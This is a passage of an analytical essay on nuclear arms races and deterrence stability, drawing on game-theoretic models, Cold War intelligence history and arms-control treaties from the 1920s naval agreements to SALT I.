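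In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, however, Intriligator and Brito (1984) built a model of a missile war in which an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on where each begins and ends.

An arms race can make both sides safer. As a simplified example, suppose that 100 retaliating warheads are enough to deter an attack, and that each missile carries one warhead with a 70% chance of destroying a silo. If each side has 100 missiles, an attacker that fires one at every silo leaves its victim with 30, which is too few. If each side has 400, the victim keeps 120, which is enough. But better accuracy can undo this. If the chance of destroying a silo rises to 90%, only 40 of the 400 survive, and each side needs at least 1,000 missiles to be safe again.

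Intriligator and Brito concluded that the race to build more weapons during the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war and gave some protection against improvements in weapons. They also found that a race to build better weapons can make crises less stable.

In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) plot the damage that rival A can do on one axis and the damage that rival B can do on the other. Once both figures are high enough, the rivals enter a "cone" of mutual deterrence, which the superpowers reached around 1974. The model implies that getting there was dangerous, because they first had to cross one region where neither could deter the other and another where only the stronger could. An effective missile defence would push them back out of the cone by reducing the damage that one of them could do.

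Kugler and Zagare ask why no war broke out during the build-up. The United States may have held back because it was content with the world as it was, but that hardly explains why the Soviet Union did not attack China while China was building its first nuclear forces. Within the model, their best answer is luck. Alternatively, leaders may be deterred by much less retaliation than the modellers assumed, as Kennedy's caution in 1962 suggests. If so, the later build-up added less safety than the model implies.

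### Missile defence, multiple warheads and Galosh

The best-known account of how two sides' reactions drive an arms race concerns missile defence. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. If B builds one, fewer of A's retaliatory warheads will arrive, so A wants more warheads. A can add them without building more missiles by fitting several to each missile and aiming them at separate targets. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), can overwhelm B's interceptors, but they also allow one of A's missiles to threaten several of B's silos. B then has a reason to defend its silos or add missiles of its own.

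In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor through Moscow, and the Americans named it Galosh. Two years later a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described the system being built around the city. Its six complexes would have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. American intelligence expected the system to work well against a small attack by existing missiles and to fail against a very heavy one.

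The Americans were less sure about another Soviet system, which they called Tallinn. It already had at least 22 complexes, and analysts disagreed about whether it was meant to stop bombers or missiles. Satellite photographs showed buildings, roads and fences, but Manteuffel explains in *An enigma behind the curtain* that they could not show what the missile or its radars could do.

McNamara called American knowledge of Soviet missile defences "much more sketchy" than knowledge of Soviet offensive missiles, but he still thought the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have some kind of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. As a hedge, the Pentagon had already sped up work on Poseidon and proposed the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three MIRVs. McNamara examined a case with 7,200 Soviet interceptors by 1974, 75 times the number of launchers planned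 for Moscow, which he acknowledged exceeded the intelligence estimates.

The preparations soon exceeded the threat. Unredacted (2017), a blog on declassified records, reports that in early 1968 more than 100 Minuteman missiles would have struck the supposed ABM network, including Tallinn sites, although it describes Tallinn as an air-defence system. A declassified American memorandum, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, reports a colonel's judgment that the United States had already built or programmed enough to overwhelm a far greater defence than intelligence expected. This resembles the worked example, in which both sides build too much because one has misjudged the other.

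McNamara expected Moscow to react in the same way to an American system. By his figures, a light defence costing about $9.9 billion would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 15 million if the Soviets did not respond to it. If they added 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise to 90 million. He called it a "virtual certainty" that they would act to maintain their deterrent.

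McNamara made this argument publicly in a September 1967 speech. He called it the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), and then announced a limited ABM system anyway, ostensibly against China. Morton Halperin later looked to bureaucratic and domestic politics to explain the decision. McNamara's own memorandum supports that explanation: the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system, Congress had funded one without being asked, and McNamara expected most Americans to favour building one just because the Soviets were.

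### What else drove the build-up

The timing casts serious doubt on the story that the United States developed MIRVs in response to Galosh, the Soviet missile defence system. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had conceived of MIRVs in 1961 and 1962, when they found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. They realised only later that the same warheads could get through missile defences. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, testified that Congress had been paying for MIRV research before the United States knew about Galosh. Leitenberg treats this testimony as very strong evidence that the real purpose of MIRVs was to hit more targets.

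It is strong evidence that Galosh did not give rise to MIRVs, but weaker evidence that fear of Soviet defences played no part. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the Air Force was already speeding up its work on ways to penetrate such defences in 1961, at the same time as new estimates of Soviet ABM capability. American planners could have been reacting to a system they expected but had not yet seen.

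Officials also wanted MIRVs for different reasons. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that McNamara wanted them in case the Soviets built an ABM system, while the military wanted more warheads to destroy more targets. Leitenberg adds that MIRVs helped McNamara resist the Joint Chiefs' demands for more missiles, since each missile could cover several targets. The military had no single view either, because the Chiefs at first preferred one large warhead per missile and civilian officials had to persuade them otherwise.

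Events after the 1972 ABM Treaty are harder to reconcile with the original story. The treaty removed the threat of a nationwide Soviet defence, but the Nixon administration never considered giving up its MIRVs. The Soviets then deployed their own, although they faced no extensive American defence either. *MIRV* (1976), an American history of the weapon, set out to explain why. The Soviets may have been reacting to American MIRVs, and Leitenberg says it might have been surprising if they had done anything else.

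Herbert York, a physicist who wrote a history of the programme in 1972, blamed technological momentum. He thought so many projects were producing the necessary parts that no administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs. Leitenberg objects that York conflated developing a weapon with deciding to deploy it. The Soviets had used similar technology in their early Venus probes to release a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite, but did not go on to build MIRVs at the time. Leitenberg's argument is stronger, since governments often develop weapons that they never deploy.

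American leaders also wanted better weapons for political reasons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they kept improving their forces partly to reassure allies and to persuade hawks at home that the United States could still defend its interests. Kennedy increasingly doubted the military value of nuclear superiority, but in November 1962 he told the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer that superior forces had brought success in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2021) concludes from its documents that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage.

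Statistical tests give the model little support. Richardson pointed to the rapid growth of military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, but such growth could also come from domestic pressures in each country or from a shared fear of a third country. Smith reports that most surveys of later work find only limited evidence of stable equations linking two countries' arms over time. India and Pakistan appeared to fit the model from 1962 until 1997, but apparently not afterwards. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction scheme "highly dubious, if not completely false", because histories of individual weapons show that governments followed their own internal priorities.

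However, most of these tests compare military spending, so they would miss some real reactions. For example, a country can answer an interceptor by putting extra warheads on missiles it was going to buy anyway.

### What remains of the model

The dispute affects present policy, because critics of new American weapons have argued since the early 1960s that other countries will hold back if Washington does. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) opposes this view and argues that it survives because few people know the Cold War history. The MIRV case supports the institute to some extent, since MIRVs remained after the threat of the missile defences they were supposedly built to counter had been removed. But rivals do take account of each other. McNamara explicitly hedged against what the Soviets might build, and Acton finds that fear for the survival of Soviet forces was important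 in Khrushchev's 1962 decision to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons.

Richardson's k also covers reactions that have nothing to do with fear. When the Soviets built more missile bases, American planners had more targets and wanted more warheads to destroy them. Arms-race instability, as defined here, requires fear of a first strike, so even an equation that fit the numbers perfectly would not show that fear had caused the race.

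In the model, pressures from budgets, bureaucracies and alliances increase g and h. In the worked example, if each side judges the other correctly but g and h rise from 10 to 20, both arsenals settle at 40, the same level as when each side overestimated the other by half. An observer who saw only the arsenals could not tell which had happened. Better information would bring them back down to 20 if overestimation was the cause, but would leave them at 40 if g and h had risen.

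## Why a balance must be recognised as well as measured

Several writers on strategy and diplomacy have argued that rivals need both accurate information about each other's forces and an understanding of the balance that each knows the other shares. The argument has four premises.

1. Whether a government strikes first in a crisis, or builds more weapons in peacetime, depends on what it expects its rival to do.
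2. Force estimates, even good ones, do not settle those expectations.
3. An understanding that each side knows the other shares can settle them.
4. Agreement can create such an understanding and maintain it.

If all four hold, stability needs both recognition and forces that can survive an attack. Recognition cannot replace survivable forces, because if two governments know that their missiles are exposed, and each knows that the other knows it, they only have better reason to be afraid.

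### Belief, knowledge and acceptance

If A believes that neither A nor B could disarm the other by striking first, A has no hope of escaping retaliation, but this is a private belief and implies nothing about what B believes. If both believe it and are right, they have mutual knowledge. A may still suspect that B's generals have persuaded themselves that a strike would work, so A also needs to know that B knows it would not. B, in turn, needs to know that A knows that B knows, because otherwise B may worry that A will attack out of a groundless fear of a strike by B. They have common knowledge only when every further statement of this kind is also true.

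A government can also know where it stands and refuse to treat the situation as settled. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, writes that many American policymakers will not publicly acknowledge mutual nuclear vulnerability with China as a lasting fact, even if they privately know it is one. Beijing could know what they privately think and still wonder whether Washington means to escape that vulnerability. Gallagher also argues that Soviet leaders read the 1972 ABM Treaty as American acceptance of mutual vulnerability. They did not expect Ronald Reagan's later plan for a missile shield to neutralise their weapons any time soon, but they opposed it because they took it as proof that Washington no longer accepted the need for restraint. Mutual recognition therefore requires each side to accept the same description of the balance and to know that the other accepts it.

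### The crisis game with a small private error

In the crisis game, "both wait" and "both strike" were equilibria. The threshold for striking was 0.57 when the attacker lost 40 in a successful first strike and 0.25 when it lost only 10. Each side knew these payoffs exactly and knew that the other did too. Economists have found that removing this shared certainty can change the outcome even when each side's information is almost perfect.

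Suppose that each government must estimate c, the loss it would suffer from its own successful first strike, and that each estimate may be off by up to 1 in either direction. As before, a side loses 70 if both strike and 100 if it waits and the rival strikes. If c were below zero, attacking would be better than peace, so a government whose estimate was below zero would strike whatever it expected its rival to do.

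A government that sees a figure just above zero would prefer peace. But its rival's separate estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival has seen a figure below zero and will strike. At even odds, the average loss is 50 from waiting and about 35 from striking, so this government strikes too. A government that sees a slightly higher figure now faces the same problem, and so on until c reaches 30, where the average loss from striking is also 50 (half of 30 plus half of 70).

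Peace can therefore survive when c is 40, but not when it is 10. When c is 10, both governments know that peace is better than a successful attack, and each knows that the other knows it, but this is not common knowledge. If A sees a figure of 10, it knows that the true loss is at least 9 and that B has seen at least 8. But if B had seen 8, B would have to accept that A might have seen only 6, and after five such steps the figure reaches zero.

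van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the general result for games with two players and two choices each. As the private error shrinks to nothing, the players have to choose what game theorists call the risk-dominant outcome. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024), a set of lecture slides, this is roughly the best reply for a player who thinks the other's choices equally likely. At even odds waiting costs 50 in both versions of the crisis game, while striking costs 55 in the first and 40 in the second.

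Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, a paper they published in a journal in 2010, applied this idea to war. They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a side would gain by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and the pre-emptive motive is what it would save by attacking a rival that is about to attack. If both sides know the value of peace exactly, and know that they both know it, only the predatory motive affects whether peace can last. If their private estimates differ even slightly, both motives matter, and two equally armed sides can keep the peace only if

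F + W − S < V.

Here F is the result of making a surprise attack, W the result when both sides attack, S the result of suffering a surprise attack, and V the value of lasting peace. In the crisis game V is 0, and the left side is −10 in the first version and +20 in the second. Meeting the condition makes peace possible but not certain. "Both strike" remains an equilibrium in their model, because a side sure of being attacked does better by attacking too.

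Making both sides' weapons more destructive always helps peace under shared certainty, because a surprise attacker suffers more too, but it may not help when each side has a private estimate that could be wrong. Suppose new weapons raise the surprise attacker's loss from 40 to 45, the loss when both attack from 70 to 75, and the victim's loss from 100 to 130. War is now worse in every case, yet the left side has risen from −10 to +10 and peace can no longer survive. If the weapons are instead so destructive that everyone loses 200 however the war begins, the left side is −200 and peace is far more secure than before.

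Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that nuclear weapons will typically deter, while weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic guns, may make war more likely. They also find that unequal forces can sometimes keep the peace where equal forces could not, because a much stronger side has little to fear from waiting and a much weaker one gains little by striking first. The weaker side must still have enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive.

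People do not always choose as this theory predicts. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports that only half of the subjects chose the risk-dominant strategy, although it also led to the best-paying equilibrium. Ministers in a crisis also seem unlikely to work through five layers of a rival's reasoning. The mathematics shows that a small doubt can remove a good reason for waiting, but not how often real governments would act on that doubt.

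### What estimates could not settle

Between 1957 and 1961 American intelligence greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, an error that became known as the missile gap. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that in December 1957, soon after the launch of Sputnik, the official forecast was 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

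The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reports that the agencies re-examined all their evidence in August 1960 and could not positively identify a single launching site apart from the known test range. Yet the Director of Central Intelligence preferred a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The analysts had tried to calculate how many missiles Moscow would need to attack American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful.

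US intelligence officials even disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the estimators decided that finding no firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of evidence was important and that dismissing it led to unrealistically high estimates.

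In September 1961 the agencies' estimates of how many launchers the Soviets had that summer still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Satellite photographs then led to a revised estimate of 10 to 25, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented again and put the number at about 50. But the CIA history reports that American intelligence could follow the Soviet force accurately from then on, so if the problem was only bad information, satellites had largely solved it.

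The agencies had also disagreed about Soviet aims and beliefs, which no satellite could photograph. By 1960 most of them thought that Soviet leaders wanted their forces mainly for deterrence and believed that both sides were already deterred. The chief of Air Force intelligence did not accept that mutual deterrence existed, or that Soviet leaders believed it did. He thought they wanted enough superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. Garthoff finds the same dissent in most estimates on the subject over the next thirty years, even after satellites had made it possible to count the missiles.

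In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence gave a separate group, Team B, the data behind the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), its task was to decide whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimators thought. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* traced the exercise to concern about the growth of Soviet strategic forces and disagreement over "the meaning of this growth". The committee did not try to judge which group was right.

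In the crisis game, each side also has to estimate how the other will respond to its actions. Analysts can rarely check such forecasts. *On the Accuracy*, a CIA article, explains that they may estimate how other countries would respond to an action that the United States then never takes. Garthoff adds that American estimators usually treated Soviet intentions as fixed, although those intentions depended partly on American policy, including policy based on the estimates.

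Rivals may also disagree about simple numbers. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate of 4,325,000. The CIA's director ordered a review, and the agency pressed the military services to justify their figures, which in many cases they could not. By May all the services had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

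The two sides never resolved a similar dispute at the Vienna talks on conventional forces in central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1989. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported about 805,000 ground troops in the area, roughly 150,000 fewer than NATO's estimate. The West wanted both alliances to reduce to the same ceiling, so the starting figure determined how many troops the East would have to withdraw. Either alliance would have conceded part of the bargain by accepting the other's number. In 1960, by contrast, the Americans could correct their estimate without giving anything up.

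Rivals must also decide which weapons to count. American analysts estimated in 1960 that Moscow needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff thinks the analysts had projected American priorities onto Soviet planners. The analysts regarded Europe as peripheral, while Moscow faced Western nuclear forces nearby. In the 1970s American officials argued among themselves and with Moscow over whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber in the balance of long-range weapons. The US Air Force stressed that it had some intercontinental capability, while the CIA thought it better suited to targets nearer the Soviet Union. Both descriptions could be true, so better intelligence about the aircraft would not have settled the dispute.

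### Why exchanging messages may not be enough

If estimates cannot settle what the rivals expect of each other, talking can fail to settle it too, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. Only one of the two players learns which game they are playing, and the other has to find out from messages that may get lost. Even if many statements of the form "A knows that B knows" are true, the situation can be very different from common knowledge.

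To see how this happens in the crisis game, suppose A has been preparing an attack but calls it off and sends B a message saying so. B's system automatically confirms receipt, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If B receives nothing, it assumes the attack is still coming and strikes first.

If A sends the message but receives no confirmation, either the message was lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (a 0.99% chance). A should therefore put the chance that B has heard nothing and will strike at about 50.25%. With vulnerable forces, A does better to strike whenever that chance is above 25%, so it strikes after all. If B has sent a confirmation but received no reply, it likewise concludes that A probably did not receive it, and strikes too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through.

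With the safer forces, A strikes only if the chance of an attack is above 57%, so it waits even without a confirmation. Once B has received A's first message, it can rely on A to wait, so a single message is enough. Rivals with safer forces therefore need less assurance about each other.

How the two sides communicate also matters. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can choose the riskier but more rewarding action without anything close to common knowledge. In the crisis game, suppose that a neutral observer broadcasts that neither side is preparing to attack, and that each side has a 1% chance of missing the broadcast. A side that hears it puts the chance that the other missed it at only 1%, so it can wait even if its forces are vulnerable. A thousand confirmations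 would not let it do so. Some other changes to the setting do not help. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

These results suggest that two governments may gain more from signing a text together in public than from a series of private assurances. One possible objection to the third premise is that no treaty could produce an endless chain of knowledge. The broadcast does not produce one either, but it makes each side confident enough to wait.

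### Balances that states agree on

In *A World Restored*, his 1957 book on the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, Henry Kissinger argued that a balance of forces can restrain states, but that an international order is stable only if the major powers also accept it as legitimate. By legitimacy he meant agreement on which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods are permissible. A power that rejects the whole order will not feel secure whatever the others offer it.

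*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which Kissinger co-wrote, describes how the superpowers learned to limit themselves during the Cold War. Once neither could attack without being destroyed itself, each gradually came to understand this, held back and found ways to persuade the other to do the same. In this account, the arsenals made restraint sensible, but restraint also required each side to recognise its position and influence the other.

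Kissinger also explained how governments that did not trust each other could make an agreement work. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time, he wrote that the ceiling on weapons should be high enough that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm the other side. If each side may have 1,000 missiles, for example, 50 hidden ones make little difference, but if the limit is 50, hiding another 50 doubles the force. Under the higher ceiling, each side can count on noticing any cheating that matters, and knows that the other can too.

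Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar and former British arms control official, examined the same problem in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He distinguished a balance of power that arises by chance from one that states deliberately create, and separated whether a balance exists from whether people believe it does. Gallagher explains that Schelling defined stability as consistent behaviour around which expectations could converge. Bull's idea of order also required this behaviour to serve basic goals shared by all members of a society of states. He thought cooperation would last only if the rules were fair and had everyone's consent, because a state that felt cheated would try to evade or overturn them.

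In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that a community of American experts had developed the theory of nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government to adopt it and helped to spread it to the Soviet Union. If he is right, people had to learn the idea of a stable balance before governments could negotiate about one. Jervis had made a similar point by using "realize" in two senses, to mean that rivals must understand their common interest and then put it into practice.

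These writers support the fourth premise, but a signed agreement does not prove that its parties share an understanding. Gallagher points out that governments with different assumptions may accept the same measure for different reasons. The agreement could then fail when circumstances change and those reasons no longer lead them to support the same measure.

She also quotes Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst, who argues that governments can call "just about any configuration of strategic forces" stable or unbalanced, depending on the politics of the moment. If so, a joint declaration that the balance is stable may mean very little. But declarations do not change what would happen in a war. If one side would gain more from attacking than from peace, agreeing to call the balance stable will not change that. Recognition can help only where each side already does best by waiting as long as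 the other waits.

### If retaliation is certain

Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of a major war so obvious that even ill-informed leaders will be careful. On this view, a state that can retaliate does not need its rival to share its theory of stability.

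The crisis game supports this objection to the first premise. When both forces can retaliate in full, striking is never better than waiting, so even a government that badly misjudges its rival has no reason to attack.

However, an attacker is deterred by its own belief that retaliation will follow. Brodie wrote that retaliation did not have to be certain, and that belief in a good chance of it would be enough. Belief matters on both sides, since a government that could retaliate in full may still fear that its rival does not realise this.

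The objection is weaker still for decisions about building weapons. A government may be sure that its missiles are safe today but not that they will be safe in ten years, when the rival may have better sensors or missile defences, so it has to guess what the rival plans to build. In the 1960s, McNamara did not doubt that the United States could retaliate, yet he prepared for Soviet missile defences far larger than intelligence expected.

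### Deterrence through ambiguity

A state may also be safer if its rival is unsure about the balance. Gallagher writes that China has resisted American requests for information about its nuclear forces partly because revealing the exact number or location of its weapons might tempt the United States to try a disarming first strike. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has argued that China long relied on this uncertainty. American leaders could not be sure a first strike would destroy every Chinese weapon, and this could deter them even though retaliation was not assured.

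In the crisis game, an attacker loses only 10 in a successful surprise attack when forces are vulnerable. Suppose both sides hide some missiles, so that an attacker sees a chance q of suffering full retaliation and losing 100 instead. Its expected loss from a surprise attack is then 10 + 90q. If the other payoffs stay the same, this loss exceeds 30 when q is more than about 22%, so peace can survive small private errors. In this case, both sides are safer because each knows less about the other's weapons.

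But even deterrence of this kind requires some shared understanding. A must realise that B may have hidden missiles, and B must know that A realises this, or B will still fear an attack. Both must accept that neither could be sure of destroying all the other's missiles, but they do not need to agree on how many there are.

Ambiguity can also stimulate an arms race, because a government that cannot see its rival's force may assume the worst. American intelligence judged in September 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force was small, although Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* reports that the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both struggled to make policy in response to an apparently growing Soviet advantage. Satellites then showed Washington how small the Soviet force was, but Moscow still did not accept its inferior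 position and tried to improve it in 1962 by sending missiles to Cuba.

### Where recognition matters most

How much recognition matters depends on how much an attacker would lose by striking first. In the table below, as before, c is the loss from a successful first strike, and a side loses 70 if both strike and 100 if it waits and its rival strikes. In the last row, a side instead loses 100 in any nuclear war.

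| Cost of a successful first strike | What recognition can do |
|---|---|
| c is below 0 | Very little, because attacking is better than peace |
| c is between 0 and 30 | Make peace possible, although slight private doubts can destroy it |
| c is above 30 | Keep suspicion below the level at which striking becomes the better choice |
| Full retaliation is certain in every case | Little during a crisis, because waiting is never worse than striking |

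In the third row, a government does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above c/(c + 30). This threshold is 57% when c is 40 and 77% when c is 100. Recognition therefore matters most in the second row and gradually less as c rises.

The exact boundaries depend on invented payoffs, but a different kind of model also gives a dangerous middle range. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), countries first choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to fight. If the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, some risk of war remains in every period.

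Real governments may also disagree about which row describes them. Suppose B believes its retaliation is certain, while A believes it could destroy nearly all of B's missiles in a first strike. B may refuse to give way in a crisis because it is confident A would not dare to attack. A may see this refusal as a sign that war is coming and decide to strike while it still can. The danger comes from the difference between the two estimates, each of which may have made the side that held it feel secure before the crisis.

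## How treaties turn a balance into agreed rules

Two governments with conflicting private estimates of the military balance can still sign the same treaty. Each can keep its own estimate, but both now have a jointly written description of the balance, and each knows that the other has accepted it. Negotiators have built such descriptions from eight kinds of provision, although few treaties have contained all eight.

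| Provision | What it lets each government believe |
|---|---|
| Unit | Both sides are adding up the same thing |
| Counting rule | A doubtful weapon counts the same way in both capitals |
| Ceiling | The rival cannot lawfully build past a known size |
| Data exchange | The rival has committed itself to figures open to checking |
| Protection of satellites | The rival knows what others can see and has agreed to let them look |
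| Inspections | Weapons that satellites cannot count match the rival's own figures |
| Commission | A puzzling event may be innocent, and there is somewhere to ask about it |
| Notice before withdrawal | The rival will not openly leave the limits overnight |

### The naval treaties and the search for a unit

After the First World War, American naval officers wanted a fleet as large as Britain's and at least five-thirds the size of Japan's, a ratio of 5:5:3. Before the Washington conference of 1921–22, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, for a "yardstick" for comparing fleets, according to historian William Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). The negotiators chose tonnage as the measure. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office,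 1924) limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy.

A ton then had to mean the same thing in every navy. The five powers agreed to weigh a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They applied this definition only to new ships, however, and let existing ones keep their national ratings. In 1927 the British revealed that they had used a different measure, the "legend" ton, for theirs, and that their capital ships really came to about 604,000 tons. The treaty had openly allowed Britain somewhat more tonnage than the United States until older ships were replaced, but the real figure brought the ratio closer to 6:5:3.

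The governments also disagreed about what the ratios meant. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on naval limits, argued that equal fleets would not give equal sea power, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests. Japan accepted the smallest share of the three leading navies only after the United States promised to build no new bases or fortifications in the western Pacific. A larger fleet with nowhere nearby to refuel was less of a threat to a Japanese fleet close to home.

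The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build. TIME reported in 1927 that this had produced a new type of "super-cruiser" built to those limits. Britain and its empire were building 13, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two.

The three countries met at Geneva that summer to extend the ratio to cruisers. The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and the British. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, which would have brought their total to about 600,000 tons. They needed many ships to patrol their long shipping routes, while the Americans had few bases and needed large ships that could travel far. A ceiling of 300,000 tons would allow 30 large cruisers or 60 of half the size, and no one could tell from the tonnage which fleet was stronger. Jones concluded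 that the British had never really accepted parity, and the conference failed.

Two years later the U.S. government tried to find a better unit. In a July telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (U.S. State Department, 1929), Henry Stimson suggested comparing ships by displacement, guns and age, though he did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety". By the time of a later State Department telegram, the two governments had agreed on parity and on using some yardstick. The Americans wanted to use a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard, but the discounts for smaller guns and older ships were still not settled.

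Even the Americans could not agree on the discounts. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board thought it kept 50%. If these factors are multiplied together, thirty 7,000-ton cruisers of that age with 6-inch guns would be worth about 121,000 tons using Jones's figure for age and about 101,000 using the Board's. The difference is equal to two new heavy cruisers, at a time when the British and American positions were only three heavy cruisers apart. The Americans also kept their values secret from the British, so the yardstick could not give the two sides a common description of their fleets.

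The London treaty of 1930 dropped the formula. The parties divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and set a ceiling for each, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

| Cruiser limits | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns over 6.1 inches (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Smaller guns (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
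| Maximum number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The Americans could also give up any of their last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If they gave up all three, their total would be 338,998 tons, against 339,000 for the British. The negotiators had apparently worked backwards from equal totals to find the exchange rate. The rate was a poor guide to how 6-inch guns would fare against 8-inch guns in battle, but both governments could use it to calculate the same totals, which the secret yardsticks had not allowed.

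The three powers also agreed to report the size and largest gun of each new warship within a month of starting it and again within a month of finishing it. If a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened one of them, that power could exceed its limits after telling the others by how much and why. The others could then expand in proportion. This rule let a power respond to an outside country without leaving its treaty partners to guess whom the new ships were meant for.

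### Unequal numbers in SALT I

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles, set its limits in launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Satellites could find silos and submarines under construction but could not count the warheads inside a missile. The totals below come from the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021), which reproduces the agreement with an official account of it.

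| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

To go above its starting number of submarine launchers, each side had to dismantle one older launcher for each one it added. The Americans, for example, could reach 710 submarine launchers by scrapping 54 old land-based launchers, which would keep their combined total at 1,710.

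The Americans accepted a large Soviet lead in launchers partly because they led in warheads. They were already fitting several warheads to each missile, and the agreement limited neither this nor bombers, in which the United States was ahead. They also had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviets were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes. If each submarine had 12 tubes, eight a year would add 480 tubes in five years. The agreement allowed 210, and only as replacements. An American defence of the terms published by the State Department likewise compared them with what would have happened without an agreement.

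Critics answered that the Soviet lead would matter more later. A witness before Congress, whose testimony the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprinted, pointed out that the Soviets could keep far more launchers and far more throw weight, the total payload their missiles could lift. Once they learned to put several warheads on each missile, they could use that payload to overtake the Americans in warheads. Officials defending the agreement conceded that "Soviet potential for increasing warheads" was a problem, but replied that only a ban on multiple warheads could have solved it and that no such ban could be obtained. The critics had identified a real weakness in counting launchers. In the missile exchange worked out earlier, 100 missiles with ten warheads each were far more dangerous than 100 with one, yet a treaty that counts launchers treats the two forces as equal. The Interim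 Agreement could therefore serve as a balance for only a few years, and the parties limited it to five.

The treaty totals also differed from the number of missiles ready to fire. In October 1972 the Americans estimated that the Soviets had 1,527 operational land-based launchers and 516 on submarines, according to a document posted by The Black Vault. These figures were 91 and 224 below the totals counted under the agreement, because the negotiators had included launchers still under construction. The agreement did not state how many land-based launchers either side had. Each side promised to start building no new ones after 1 July 1972, so the Americans only had to notice new silos and did not need Moscow to confirm their figure.

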